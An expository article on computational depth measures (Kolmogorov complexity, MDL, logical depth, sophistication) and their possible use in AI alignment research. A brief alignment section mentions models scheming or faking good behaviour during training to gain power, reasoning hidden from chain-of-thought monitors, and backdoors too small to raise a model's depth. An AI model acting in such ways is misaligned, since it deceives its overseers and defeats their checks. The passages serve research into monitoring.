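# Computational depth measures and what they reveal about machine learning models

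## Structure, randomness and computing time in a piece of data

Computational depth measures are attempts to quantify how much structure a digital object contains, or how much computing it takes to produce that object. The object might be a text, an image or the weights of a neural network (the numbers that training adjusts). Two older measures of information, Shannon entropy and Kolmogorov complexity, are unsuitable for this because both give their highest scores to pure noise. Most depth measures were originally designed to fix that problem. Machine learning researchers have since adopted them in the hope of describing precisely what a model computes, what it can learn from its data and which goals it pursues.

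Four strings, each a million bits long, are enough to show the defect. The zero string is all zeros. The fair string records a million tosses of a fair coin, with 1 for heads. The pi string holds the first million binary digits of pi, and looks just like the fair string when written out. The biased string records a million tosses of a coin that lands heads one time in ten, so about 100,000 of its bits are ones.

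### Entropy and Kolmogorov complexity

Claude Shannon introduced entropy in 1948 to work out how many bits a sender needs, on average, to transmit messages from a random source. If the source emits message x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H = Σ p(x) · log₂(1/p(x)).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss, so a million independent tosses have an entropy of a million bits. For the biased coin, the formula gives 0.1 · log₂(10) + 0.9 · log₂(10/9), or about 0.469 bits per toss, which is about 469,000 bits for a million tosses. A source that can only emit zeros has no entropy, and the same is true of a source that can only emit the binary digits of pi. But someone who did not know where the digits came from, and estimated the entropy from how often 0 and 1 occur, would put it at about a million bits for a million digits.

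Entropy is awkward to apply to a single string because it is a property of the source that produces the string. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) point out in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* that a source with only two possible messages has an entropy of at most 1 bit, however intricate the messages are. They also quote the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, who thought Shannon's definition convincing for "a stream of congratulatory telegrams" but could not see how to apply it to a novel.

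Kolmogorov wanted a quantity for individual objects. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and halts. Ray Solomonoff and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the same quantity independently in the 1960s. The shortest program for the zero string is a fixed instruction to print zeros, plus the number of zeros, which takes about 30 bits to write in a form that marks its own end. The program for the pi string uses the same 30 bits to give the number of digits, plus a few lines of code to calculate them.

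The fair string almost certainly has no short program, because there are far fewer short programs than strings of that length. At most one string in 2^c has a program c or more bits shorter than itself, so the chance of saving even 20 bits on a million fair tosses is below one in a million. For the biased string, K is close to the entropy. Grünwald and Vitányi give the general theorem that the average K of a source's outputs is never below the entropy and exceeds it by at most the complexity of the source's probability distribution, plus a constant. The biased coin's distribution has a very short description, "a coin that lands heads one time in ten", so the gap is small.

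| String (a million bits) | Entropy of the source | Kolmogorov complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | about 30 bits plus a tiny program |
| Fair | 1,000,000 | about 1,000,000 |
| Pi | 0 | about 30 bits plus a few lines of code |
| Biased | about 469,000 | about 469,000 |

Coin tosses score highest in both columns, and the biased coin scores much higher than pi. Shalizi, in *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science*, calls Kolmogorov complexity "quite useless" for measuring the complexity of natural systems, partly because it peaks when the parts of a system are independent of one another, whereas people who call something complex usually mean that its parts depend strongly on each other. Dehghani (2025), in *Compression, Regularity, Randomness and Emergent Structure*, surveys several decades of such measures and reaches a compatible view, that randomness and structure are separate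 properties which often occur together, so inverting a measure of one does not give a measure of the other.

### Which machine runs the program

K is usually treated as a property of the string, even though program length depends on the language, because switching between universal machines changes K by at most an additive constant. A universal machine can simulate any other machine when its input begins with a description of that machine. For example, putting a Java interpreter written in LISP in front of the shortest Java program for x gives a LISP program for x. The LISP complexity of x therefore exceeds its Java complexity by at most roughly the length of the interpreter, which does not depend on x. The same argument works in the other direction, with a LISP interpreter written in Java.

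Universality alone does not guarantee that complexities measured on different machines differ by at most a constant. Vitányi (2020), in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, describes a machine that accepts a program only if it is written twice in succession. That machine can still compute everything, but every complexity doubles, so no constant bounds the difference. The reference machine must be able to simulate each other machine with a fixed number of extra program bits.

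Tromp (2006), in *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic*, designed a minimal programming language to keep the constants small. The universal machine in Tromp's later *Binary Lambda Calculus* takes 232 bits. With it, every string has a program at most 4 bits longer than the string itself, provided the machine can detect where its input ends. An interpreter for Brainfuck, a quite different language, takes 829 bits. The universal Turing machine that Roger Penrose wrote out in full for a popular book has a less economical design and needs 5,495 bits.

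The choice of language doesn't matter when comparing 469,000 bits with a million, but it matters a great deal for short objects. According to *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010), Kolmogorov held that the complexity of *War and Peace* is practically unique under any reasonable choice of machine. For very short strings, Zenil and colleagues developed a popular method that estimates complexity from how often small Turing machines print them. Vitányi criticises this method because it relies on a theorem that is exact only up to a constant. He puts that constant at well over 100 bits, while the complexities in question are below about 20. Any comparison between two descriptions of a few hundred bits each has to specify the language, and another language might reverse the result.

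### Upper bounds without lower bounds

No program can compute K. If somebody had written one that was ten million bits long, we could wrap it in a loop that goes through all strings in order of length and prints the first whose complexity is at least twenty million bits. Such a string must exist because there are only finitely many programs shorter than that. The loop adds a few thousand bits at most, so the combined program would be barely longer than ten million bits, yet it would print a string that no program under twenty million bits can print. This contradiction rules out the ten-million-bit program, and the same argument with a higher target rules out longer ones. Vitányi proves a stronger result for a slight variant of K, which is that any program that outputs a value for infinitely many strings must be wrong for at least one of them.

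K(x) can still be approximated from above. If we run every program up to roughly the length of x for a fixed number of steps, the length of the shortest one that prints x in that time is an upper bound on K(x). As the number of steps increases, this bound never rises, and it eventually reaches K(x). But there is no general way to tell when it has done so, and for any fixed number of steps, the bound is still too high for infinitely many strings.

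A file compressor is a quicker way to get an upper bound on K(x). The compressed file and the decompressor together form a program that prints x, so K(x) is at most their combined length. This bound can be loose. Tromp gives a 55-bit program that outputs 65,536 ones, for which the common compressor gzip needs 344 bits. Gzip doesn't shorten the pi string at all, so its bound is a million bits, even though a few lines of code can produce the string.

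*Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that exhibiting a program proves an upper bound on a string's complexity, but that there is no general way to certify that no shorter program exists. Chaitin turned this into a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem: a formal theory that proves only true statements cannot prove, of any particular string, that its complexity exceeds the theory's own by more than a constant. A mathematician can therefore be almost certain, from the counting argument above, that the fair string is incompressible and still be unable to prove it.

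Many scientists use gzip to estimate K, a practice Shalizi calls "simply a confused idea". Vitányi is more forgiving and states the assumption it needs, which is that natural data contain only regularities a good compressor can detect, and nothing like the digits of pi. Under that assumption, the compressed length is not far above K. The two positions are closer than they sound, because the compressed length is always an upper bound on K but is an estimate only under an assumption about where the data came from. That assumption can't be confirmed from the data, since the digits of pi would look like noise. It is plausible for a photograph or a rainfall record, but much less plausible for the output of a long computation, such as a trained neural network.

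### Two-part codes

The practical solution is to search only a restricted family of descriptions, rather than all programs, so that the shortest one can be found. As Grünwald acknowledges in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, some regular strings will then look random, including the digits of pi for most families.

A description of the biased string can have two parts. The first gives the number of ones, a whole number between 0 and 1,000,000, which takes log₂(1,000,001) bits, or just under 20. The second is an index into the list of all strings with that many ones. If there are exactly 100,000 ones, the index takes about 468,986 bits. The total is about 469,006 bits, compared with a million for writing the string out. A description that gives a model, followed by the bits that pick out the data given the model, is called a two-part code.

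The minimum description length (MDL) principle is to choose the model that gives the shortest two-part code. In Grünwald's notation, it minimises L(H) + L(D|H), where L(H) is the length of the model and L(D|H) is the length of the data given the model. For the biased string, MDL chooses the model with a single count over three alternatives. A fair-coin model takes almost no bits to state but leaves a million bits to send. A model in which the chance of a one depends on the previous bit needs two counts. The second count adds about 20 bits to the model and saves fewer than ten on average in the data, because the tosses are independent. A model that contains the whole string leaves no data to send but is itself a million bits long.

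The same arithmetic can be used to test whether a coin is biased. *Revisiting enumerative two-part crude MDL for Bernoulli and multinomial distributions* (2016) classifies a coin as biased when the two-part code is shorter than the plain list of tosses. If exactly half of a million tosses are heads, the two-part code is about 10 bits longer than the list, so the coin counts as fair. It counts as biased once the number of heads differs from half a million by more than about 1,800.

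The model length L(H) depends on the choice of code. The figure of 20 bits assumes a code that gives every possible count the same length. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* uses the same coin example and notes that when the probability of heads is a simple number, stating that number directly can be shorter still. A difference of ten bits is harmless, but Grünwald concedes that the same model can be very long under one code and short under another. Shalizi adds that much of MDL's practical success comes from people tuning the model code until models that generalise badly get long descriptions. An ill-chosen code could describe any particular data set in a single bit. A model length is therefore meaningful only relative to the code that produced it, and that code should preferably be fixed before anyone looks at the data.

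### Two ways to discount the noise

The two-part code separates regularity from randomness, which K combines into a single number. Of the 469,006 bits, 20 describe a regularity and the rest describe randomness. One way to discount noise is therefore to count only the model part of a near-shortest description, which is the idea behind sophistication. The other is to measure the short program's running time instead of its length, which is the idea behind logical depth, proposed by the physicist Charles Bennett.

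The coin tosses score low on both measures, but the two disagree on pi. The shortest program for the fair string does little more than copy out bits it already contains, so it runs quickly and has hardly any model part. The pi string also has a small model part, since its whole program is only a few lines long, but those lines have to calculate a million digits, which takes far more steps than copying them from a list. A long English text is more likely to have a large model part, because grammar and vocabulary take many bits to state but shorten the rest of the description by many more.

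DeepMind's AlphaZero is a machine learning example similar to the pi string. It learned board games by playing against itself, without studying human games. The games' rules and the training algorithm are both short, so the trained network contains very little information by the standards of Kolmogorov complexity. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, think this conclusion is clearly wrong for a large network that plays at a superhuman level. They attribute the error to an unstated assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power. The clearest counterexample is the pseudorandom generator from cryptography, which stretches a short secret key into a long string that no reasonably fast test can tell from coin tosses. (Cryptographers conjecture that such generators exist, and much of their field depends on it.) The string has a low K, but a reasonably fast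 learner without the key can learn nothing from it. The amount of structure in an object may therefore depend on how much computing the observer can do, and several newer measures include a time limit in their definitions.

### What there is to measure in an AI system

The field of AI alignment tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Computational depth measures could be applied to a model's internal computation, its training data and its goals.

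Language models often write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer, and developers read it to check on them. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, argue that a long enough chain of reasoning steps has to pass through this text in the standard design, but could stay inside the model in other designs. The amount of computation a model can do between readable steps limits how much reasoning a monitor could miss, so an alignment researcher would want a number for it. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, want developers to track and publish such a number, which they can calculate from the design before training.

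*You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that most alignment methods work by changing the distribution of the training data, which shapes the structures inside the model and, through them, its behaviour in new situations. If researchers could measure how much learnable structure a data set holds, they would have some idea, before training, of how much of that structure a model could learn.

Goals are the most speculative of the three. The Alignment Forum article *complexity of value* claims that what humans want from an AI has high Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that no short program captures it. But *Scheming AIs* (2023), a study of whether models might fake good behaviour during training to gain power later, suggests that the goal developers train for may be far simpler, such as "get gold coins on the episode". If training favours goals with short descriptions, researchers would want to know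 how long the intended goal's description is compared with those of its rivals, because the difference would show which goal training is more likely to produce.

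## Logical depth and attempts to estimate it

Kolmogorov ended the paper that introduced his complexity measure by remarking that some objects have very short programs, but these take an absurdly long time to finish. Bédard (2020) reports in *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* that Kolmogorov planned to study such objects but published nothing more about them. More than twenty years later, Charles Bennett took up the idea and made running time the measure of complexity.

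### Bennett's definition

Bennett treats every program that prints a string as a possible explanation of where the string came from. The shortest program is the most plausible explanation because it assumes the least, and its running time is the number of steps in the string's most plausible history. Bennett's essay *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012) restates the definition from his 1988 paper, under which an object is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that computes it in fewer than d steps can be compressed by at least s bits. Bennett counts the bits that compression would remove as ad hoc assumptions, so any explanation in which the object arises in fewer than d steps requires at least s bits of them.

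Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues (2013), in *Sophistication vs Logical Depth*, use a simpler version that stays close to Bennett's:

depth_c(x) = min { time(p) : p prints x and |p| ≤ K(x) + c }.

The logical depth of x at significance level c is the running time of the fastest program that outputs x and is at most c bits longer than the shortest program that does.

The pi string shows what the significance level does. The table lists three ways to print it, with round figures for illustration.

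| Program for the pi string | Length | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Simple formula | 500 bits | 10¹² steps |
| Formula with fast multiplication | 20,000 bits | 10¹⁰ steps |
| Copy of the digits | 1,000,050 bits | 10⁷ steps |

Suppose no other program does better. At a significance level of 100 bits, only the simple formula is short enough to count, so the depth is a trillion steps. At 20,000 bits, the faster formula also counts, and the depth falls to ten billion. At a million bits, a program that copies the digits counts too, and the depth falls to the copying time. For the fair string, which can hardly be compressed, the depth is the copying time at nearly every level.

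Setting c to zero, so that only the shortest program is timed, would make Bennett's measure unstable. The shortest program might take a million years while another program, two bits longer, takes a second. Such a string shouldn't count as deep, because the fast explanation requires only two bits of coincidence. A small change to the string or to the reference machine can also change which program is shortest. According to *Randomness, Information, and Complexity* (2012), such changes can alter the depth drastically at low significance levels but matter less at high ones.

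Choosing a significance level does not remove the problem entirely. Antunes, Souto and Vitányi (2013), in *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs*, prove that for some infinite sequences of strings, raising the level by one bit at the right point reduces the depth from a value that grows faster than any computable function to one small enough to calculate. A depth quoted without its significance level therefore means little.

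They also relate the definition to one based on probability, which makes the level easier to interpret. If the machine runs random bits as its program, some runs will print x. In the probability version, the depth of x at level b is the smallest number of steps within which at least a fraction 2^−b of those runs finish. If a string is a trillion steps deep at 20 bits, fewer than one in a million of the random programs that print it finish sooner.

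We can prove that a string is deep, although the proof usually requires far too much computation. If we know a k-bit program for x, we can run every program of up to k + c bits for d steps. If none of them prints x, the depth at level c must exceed d, because K(x) is at most k. For the 500-bit program in the table, this would mean running more than 2⁵⁰⁰ programs. There is no general way to prove that a string is shallow, because we would have to show that some quick program is within c bits of the shortest, and that requires a lower bound on K.

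Easier arguments that a string is deep tend to rely on the apparent lack of a shortcut for computing it. *Randomness, Information, and Complexity* gives the example of a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all update at once by a fixed rule. Recording the middle cell for N time steps gives a string of N bits, but computing it takes about N² operations if we also have to simulate the neighbouring cells. The string is presumably deep, but a faster program might skip most of the simulation.

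### The halting sequence and Chaitin's Omega

No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually halt, but the answers are still well defined. The halting sequence lists them in order of program length, with 1 for each program that halts and 0 for each one that runs forever. For programs of up to 20 bits, it has 2,097,151 bits.

Bédard explains that far fewer bits are enough, because we only need to know how many of those programs halt, and that number takes at most 21 bits. We run all the programs in parallel until that many have halted, and then we know that the rest never will.

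Chaitin's number Omega packs the same information in another way. It is the probability that a universal machine halts when its program consists of random bits:

Ω = Σ 2^−|p|, summed over all programs p that halt.

To get the halting sequence from the first 20 bits of Omega, we again run all programs in parallel and add 2^−|p| to a running total each time one halts. Eventually the first 20 bits of the total match those of Omega. After that, no further program of 20 bits or fewer can halt, because it would add at least 2^−20 and push the total above Omega.

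Apart from a small overhead, the 20 bits of Omega and the two million bits of the halting sequence have the same Kolmogorov complexity, but their depths are very different. Omega's bits are incompressible, so a program that copies them out is both quick and close to the shortest, which makes Omega as shallow as a string of coin tosses. A near-shortest program for the halting sequence has to run until the slowest halting program finishes, and this time grows faster than any computable function as the limit on program length rises. A quick program for the sequence has to contain much of it already written out, so it is much longer than the shortest.

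Bennett calls objects like Omega "ambitious" because they set off a long computation when a computer runs them but contain no evidence that it has been carried out. The halting sequence does contain the results of the computation, and depth measures this difference.

### The slow growth law

There is no fast way to turn Omega into the halting sequence. This is an instance of Bennett's slow growth law, a theorem stating that a fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, and that a fast random process can do so only with low probability. Bennett thinks any definition of organised complexity would be problematic without such a law. His example is a flask of sterile nutrient solution. The second law of thermodynamics allows the solution to become a bacterial culture, but this will not happen quickly unless someone adds a bacterium. The culture can then grow rapidly,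 because the new bacteria are copies and add little complexity.

The proof uses Bennett's original wording. Suppose x is shallow, so that some program p prints it in t steps and is compressible by at most c bits. Suppose also that an r-bit program turns x into y in u steps. Running p and then this second program prints y in t + u steps. We could recover p from any short description of the combined program, so the combined program is compressible by at most about c + r bits. The depth of y at a significance level slightly above c + r is therefore at most t + u.

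If the process tosses coins, we add the tosses to the combined program. The chance that a run of tosses can be compressed by k or more bits is at most about 2^−k. A quick random process is therefore extremely unlikely to produce a deep object.

Training a neural network is a process of this kind, with code, data and a random seed as its input and the weights as its output. The law implies that, at a suitable significance level, the weights can be no deeper than the time needed to produce the data plus the time spent on training. Text from the internet is the product of a very long history and may be deep itself, so a model could inherit depth that its training run was too short to create. AlphaZero trained without human games, and its rules and training code are short and presumably shallow, so any great depth in its weights must have come from the training run.

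That is only an upper limit. A long training run could end with weights that a much shorter computation would also produce, or with weights that are all zero. Bennett's example is a simulated cellular automaton that gets steadily deeper at first but is shallow again after a very long time, because almost all the evidence of its history has disappeared. The law also does not distinguish useful computation from wasted computation. However, copying an object or padding it with random digits barely changes its depth. This property suits neural networks, which should not count as deep merely because they are large or still contain random numbers from before training.

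### Depth in bits instead of steps

Luís Antunes, Lance Fortnow, Dieter van Melkebeek and N. V. Vinodchandran proposed a version of depth that sets a time limit and counts the extra bits a program needs to meet it. Let K^t(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. The time-bounded depth of x is then

K^t(x) − K(x).

This quantity is called computational depth. For the pi string and the three programs in the table, it is 999,550 bits with a limit of ten million steps, 19,500 bits with a limit of ten billion, and zero with a limit of a trillion. For the fair string, it is close to zero once the limit allows enough steps to copy the string.

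The two measures read the same curve in different directions. A string's logical depth at level c is more than t steps exactly when its time-bounded depth at limit t is more than c bits. What differs is the scale. Once there is time to copy the string, time-bounded depth can't be much larger than the string's own length, whereas logical depth has no computable upper limit. A value in bits is easier to compare with other description lengths, and we can set t to match the computer we have. The disadvantage is that two strings can both have nearly the maximum number of bits at a given limit, even if one needs a minute more and the other a billion years. (Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues use a different conversion from steps to bits, under which logical depth nearly equals sophistication.)

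Both measures give a low score to the output of a cryptographic pseudorandom generator, because the generator runs quickly once it has the key. Bennett calls an object cryptic when it is hard to work out a near-shortest program from the object. Depth does not measure this difficulty, which is a serious omission if we want to know what a learner could get from the data.

### Patterns that look complex but are quick to make

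Because logical depth measures running time, it can also disagree with how complex an object looks. A short program can draw a fractal, a pattern with fine detail at every scale, in well under a second. Most people would call the picture complex, but its logical depth is not far above that of a blank page.

By Bennett's definition this is the right answer, because the picture contains no evidence of a long history. Bennett counts steps rather than bits because a small natural object can contain evidence of a very long history, while a measure in bits cannot grow much beyond the size of the object. A single DNA molecule, for example, contains evidence of billions of years of evolution, and a small fossil can do the same. Depth also keeps the length of the history separate from the strength of the evidence for it, which the significance level measures. Combining the two into a single score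 would require an arbitrary weighting. For these reasons Bennett finds measures in bits generally unsatisfactory, including a proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that counts the bits in a program for efficiently generating objects like x.

These are good reasons if the question is how an object came to exist, but weaker ones if the question is what it contains. An alignment researcher might inspect a model for a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model misbehave when its input contains a particular phrase. Such a rule could be short and quick to produce, and so add almost nothing to the model's depth.

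### Timing the decompression of images

In *Image Characterization and Classification by Physical Complexity*, Zenil, Delahaye and Gaucherel (2010) made what they believed was the first attempt to apply logical depth to a practical problem. They used a compressed file in place of the shortest program, and its decompression time as an estimate of depth. Their 56 black-and-white pictures, each 600 by 600 pixels, included faces, microprocessors, handwriting, fractals, plain colours and computer-generated noise. They saved each as a PNG file, a common format that loses no detail, and used two optimising programs that shrink such files by a further 10 to 20%.

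Decompression took only a fraction of a second, so other activity on the computer could easily distort the results. The researchers switched off background services, cleared the cache after each call and averaged at least 30 runs, with the images in a new random order each time. The slowest image took 2.46 times as long as the fastest, a difference of 0.095 seconds. File sizes varied much more, by a factor of about 160, and did not correlate significantly with decompression time.

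The images fell into eight groups with clearly different times. Microprocessors, faces, cities, engines and fractals were among the slowest, noise was in the second-fastest group, and plain colours were in the fastest. This is roughly the order we would hope for. Sorting by file size would give a different order, because noise makes the largest files.

But the order depends on the compressor. In an earlier test, the same researchers wrote a toy compressor that replaces each run of identical pixels with the pixel's value and the length of the run. They tried it on pictures of noise with increasingly large white areas. Each additional 2,000 white pixels cut the decompression time by about 0.0036 seconds, so the pictures with the most noise took longest, whereas noise was nearly the fastest to decompress with another program. Zenil, Delahaye and Gaucherel suggest using several compressors, and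 calling one image deeper than another only if it decompresses more slowly with all of them.

That would not solve the larger problem that ordinary decompressors cannot carry out long computations. A PNG decoder does a small, limited amount of work for each byte, so its running time is always roughly proportional to the amount of data. PNG would fail to compress a picture of the digits of pi, and the decoder would take about as long on it as on noise. The error is the opposite for fractals, because PNG cannot store the short program that would draw the picture. The decoder has to assemble it slowly from smaller pieces, and the fractal ends up among the deepest images.

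The compressed file and the decompressor together are one program for the image. If that program is c bits longer than the shortest, its running time is an upper bound on the image's logical depth at significance level c. This doesn't make decompression time a lower bound on depth, although the researchers describe it as one. We can't calculate c without knowing K. For a picture of the digits of pi, c would be more than 300,000 bits.

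### Running every small Turing machine

For very short strings, researchers can search for the programs directly. The coding theorem method does this with small Turing machines, which are idealised computers that read and write symbols on a tape, one cell at a time, following a fixed table of rules. The method estimates m(s), the probability that a random program prints the string s, from how often these machines print s. Leonid Levin proved that K(s), the length of the shortest program that prints s, is within a constant of log₂(1/m(s)), so strings that random programs print often also have short programs. Vitányi criticises the method for ignoring this large constant.

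*Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues, 2012) covers all of the about 26.6 trillion machines with two symbols and five internal states. The researchers used symmetries so that they only had to consider four in every eleven. The calculation took 18 days on 25 processors, with a limit of 500 steps for each machine. The machines printed 99,608 different strings of up to 49 bits, including every string of up to 11 bits and all but two of the 12-bit strings.

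The same group used a sample of 2.8 trillion machines to estimate depth, in *Correspondence and Independence of Numerical Evaluations of Algorithmic Information Measures* (2012), by Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues. For each of 99,584 strings, they looked for the machine that used the fewest instructions and recorded how long it ran. The string 0011110001011 has the highest complexity in the table, about 39 bits, but a machine can print it in 29 steps. That fits the theory, in which random-looking strings are shallow. (That a 13-bit string scores 39 bits also gives an idea of the size of the constant.)

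The string made of 10 repeated twenty times, followed by a 1, ranks among the deepest 1%, although it is much more regular and in theory should be about as shallow as a row of zeros. The machine that prints it takes 441 steps, and only 710 strings take longer. Such a small machine probably has too few rules to count efficiently, and a slightly larger one might be much faster. A significance level would have taken larger machines into account, but the researchers did not use one.

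Any string of n bits has a copying program not much longer than n bits, so it can be deep only at significance levels below about n. A 12-bit string therefore allows at most about a dozen bits of evidence, far fewer than Vitányi's constant of well over 100 bits.

The 500-step limit is another difficulty because it excludes slow machines, which are the interesting ones for depth. For example, the table omits the slowest five-state machine that halts, which runs for 47,176,870 steps. Mathematicians suspected in 2012 that this was the maximum and have since proved it. The limit does little harm to the complexity estimates, because very few machines halt later. When the researchers ran 12.3 billion random machines for up to 5,000 steps, only 50 halted after step 500.

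Soler-Toscano and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between complexity and running time, which fell to −0.06 once they controlled for string length. They take this as confirming the theory's prediction that complexity and depth are independent. But this is weak support, because running times unrelated to depth could also be uncorrelated with complexity.

In *Approximations of Algorithmic and Structural Complexity Validate Cognitive-behavioural Experimental Results*, Zenil, Marshall and Tegnér (2015) applied the estimates to short records of communication between foraging ants, the flight of fruit flies and competition in rats. They report that complexity and depth, unlike entropy and compression, reproduced the findings of earlier studies, including that the flies' behaviour is not random even without external stimuli. This suggests that the method can help to detect non-random behaviour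 in short sequences, but it does not establish how much computation an animal's brain did to produce them.

### Extending the tables to larger objects

There are about 3,600 times as many six-state machines as five-state ones, so running them all the same way would take thousands of processor-years. *Tighter Bounds for Algorithmic Complexity Estimation* (Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) still describes the five-state table as the most notable and says that six states require sampling or a partial search.

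The block decomposition method uses the existing tables on longer strings. Zenil, Hernández-Orozco and colleagues (2016), in *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy*, cut a string into short blocks, look up the complexity of each distinct block, and add a small charge for repeats:

BDM = Σ ( CTM(sᵢ) + log₂ nᵢ ).

Here CTM(sᵢ) is the table value for block sᵢ, and nᵢ is the number of times the block occurs. Zenil, Hernández-Orozco and colleagues give the example of the 18-bit string 0101…01, with overlapping blocks of 12 bits. One block occurs four times and the other three times, and each has a table value of 26.99 bits. The total is 26.99 + 26.99 + log₂4 + log₂3, or about 57.6 bits, more than three times the length of the string. They acknowledge that overlapping blocks lead to overestimates.

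When the blocks don't overlap, the method ignores their order, so rearranging them doesn't change a string's value. The pi string and the fair string each contain about 83,000 blocks of 12 bits. Only 4,096 different blocks are possible, so practically every one occurs about 20 times in each string. With the five-state table, the formula therefore gives both strings nearly the same value, below 180,000 bits. This is far too low for the fair string, whose complexity is about a million bits, and far too high for the pi string.

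Sakabe and colleagues propose a new version in which the description of one block can reuse that of another, for example when the two are mirror images. Finding the best way to reuse blocks is NP-hard, which means no known efficient method always finds it. They give a plan for implementing the idea but not a finished tool.

Block decomposition adds up program lengths but has no rule for combining running times. Adding the running times of the blocks would not give the depth of the whole string, because the sum would leave out any computation that connects one block to another.

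Researchers have nevertheless applied the method to neural networks. Sakabe and colleagues cite work in which it tracked the training of networks with binary weights more closely than entropy did, and other work that used it to study overfitting and help choose which weights to remove. These studies estimate complexity in bits, so they cannot distinguish weights that took a long computation to produce from weights that a program of the same length could produce quickly.

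## Sophistication and why it resists measurement

Methods based on tables of small machines give a single figure in bits for a whole object, including its noise, while sophistication counts only the bits that describe structure. In *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (2014), Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette think sophistication separates interesting from random information more cleanly than any other measure, but they explain why they could not use it.

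### Kolmogorov's structure function

The idea goes back to a curve that Kolmogorov proposed in 1974. A model, in this setting, is a finite set S of strings that includes x. Its size, K(S), is the length of the shortest program that lists every member of S and then halts. To pick x out of the list, we need an index of log₂|S| bits, where |S| is the number of members. The structure function gives the shortest index that a model of at most i bits allows:

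h_x(i) = min { log₂|S| : x ∈ S and K(S) ≤ i }.

The table shows four sets that contain the biased string, in round figures and assuming exactly 100,000 ones.

| Set | Model (bits) | Index (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All million-bit strings | 30 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,030 |
| Those with 100,000 ones | 50 | 468,986 | 469,036 |
| Those with 100,000 ones and the same first 100,000 bits | 47,000 | 422,000 | 469,000 |
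| The biased string alone | 469,000 | 0 | 469,000 |

If we plot the length of the index against the length of the model, the curve starts at a million bits. It drops to about 469,000 over the next 20 or so bits of model, as the model specifies the number of ones more exactly. It then falls in a straight line, losing one bit of index for every bit added to the model, until the model is the string itself. Larger models on this line only copy coin tosses out of the index.

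For the fair string, the curve is a straight line from the start, because no model can do more than copy the string. For the pi string, the curve stays close to a million bits until the model is large enough to contain a program that calculates pi, and then falls to zero.

A set and an index together describe x, so their total length can't be lower than K(x), apart from a constant. For the biased string, a 50-bit model brings the total within a few bits of this minimum. Vereshchagin and Vitányi (2002) proved in *Kolmogorov’s Structure Functions with an Application to the Foundations of Model Selection* that minimising the total always produces a model of best fit, meaning one in which x is as typical a member as possible. According to Bédard, they also proved that the curve can take essentially any shape these constraints allow.

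### From the curve to a single number

Sophistication is the model size at which the curve first comes close to the minimum:

soph_c(x) = min { K(S) : x ∈ S and K(S) + log₂|S| ≤ K(x) + c }.

The sophistication of x at significance level c is the size of the smallest model whose two-part code is at most c bits longer than K(x). At low significance levels, the sophistication is about 50 bits for the biased string and 30 for the fair string. For the pi string, it is at most the length of the shortest program, perhaps 500 bits.

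The program for S has to halt. Without this requirement, as Aaronson and colleagues point out, a short program could run all other programs in parallel and list every string of complexity at most K(x). The list would eventually be complete, although nobody could tell when. An index into it would take about K(x) bits, so every string would have a tiny model and almost no sophistication.

Moshe Koppel, who named the measure, used functions instead of sets. *Meaningful Information* also uses functions and requires them to give a value for every input. The physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd used probability distributions and called their version effective complexity. They accept a distribution P as a model of x if its complexity, K(P), plus its entropy is close to K(x), and if x is not much less probable than P's typical outputs. The effective complexity of x is the smallest K(P) among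 the accepted models. For the biased string, P is the coin that lands heads one time in ten.

Antunes and colleagues review these variants and conclude that they nearly agree. Their values and significance levels differ by at most a constant times the logarithm of the string's length.

### Sudden drops

The theorem about shapes implies that a million-bit string can have a complexity of 900,000 bits and a curve that matches the fair string's until the model reaches 900,000 bits. At that point the remaining 100,000 bits of index disappear at once. No smaller model does better than copying the string. Bédard calls such strings antistochastic. Alexey Milovanov proved that any 900,000 bits of such a string are enough to recover the other 100,000, given a small amount of extra information.

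At significance levels c below about 100,000 bits, this string has a sophistication of about 900,000 bits. Slightly above that level, the set of all million-bit strings qualifies as a model, and the sophistication drops to about 30 bits. A very small change in c can trigger such a collapse. Antunes and colleagues proved that for any large c there are infinitely many strings whose sophistication falls by three-quarters of their length when c rises by a multiple of log c. They conclude that a string's sophistication is a function of c rather than a single number.

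Luís Antunes and Lance Fortnow proposed coarse sophistication to avoid having to choose c. It adds c to the sophistication as a penalty and takes the lowest sum:

csoph(x) = min over c of { soph_c(x) + c }.

For the antistochastic string, the lowest sum is about 100,000 bits, given by the set of all million-bit strings. Bédard objects that this undervalues the strings that ought to score highest. Coarse sophistication can never be much more than half the string's length. Using the string alone as the model gives a sum of about K(x), using all strings of length n gives about n − K(x), and one of these is at most n/2. Antunes and colleagues add that the new measure is also fragile, because slightly changing the penalty's weight can change the result drastically.

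### The Busy Beaver link to logical depth

Sophistication, measured in bits, and logical depth, measured in steps, are almost the same quantity in different units. We can convert between them with the Busy Beaver function BB(k), the longest time that any program of up to k bits runs before it halts. To convert a running time into bits, we take the length of the shortest program that runs at least that long and then halts.

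Antunes and colleagues proved that the logical depth of x, converted in this way, equals its sophistication, up to errors proportional to log₂ of the length of x in both the value and the significance level. For one half of the proof, suppose x has a k-bit model. A program can list the set and pick out x by its index. Listing the set takes nearly all the running time, and a k-bit program can do it, so the converted depth is not much more than k.

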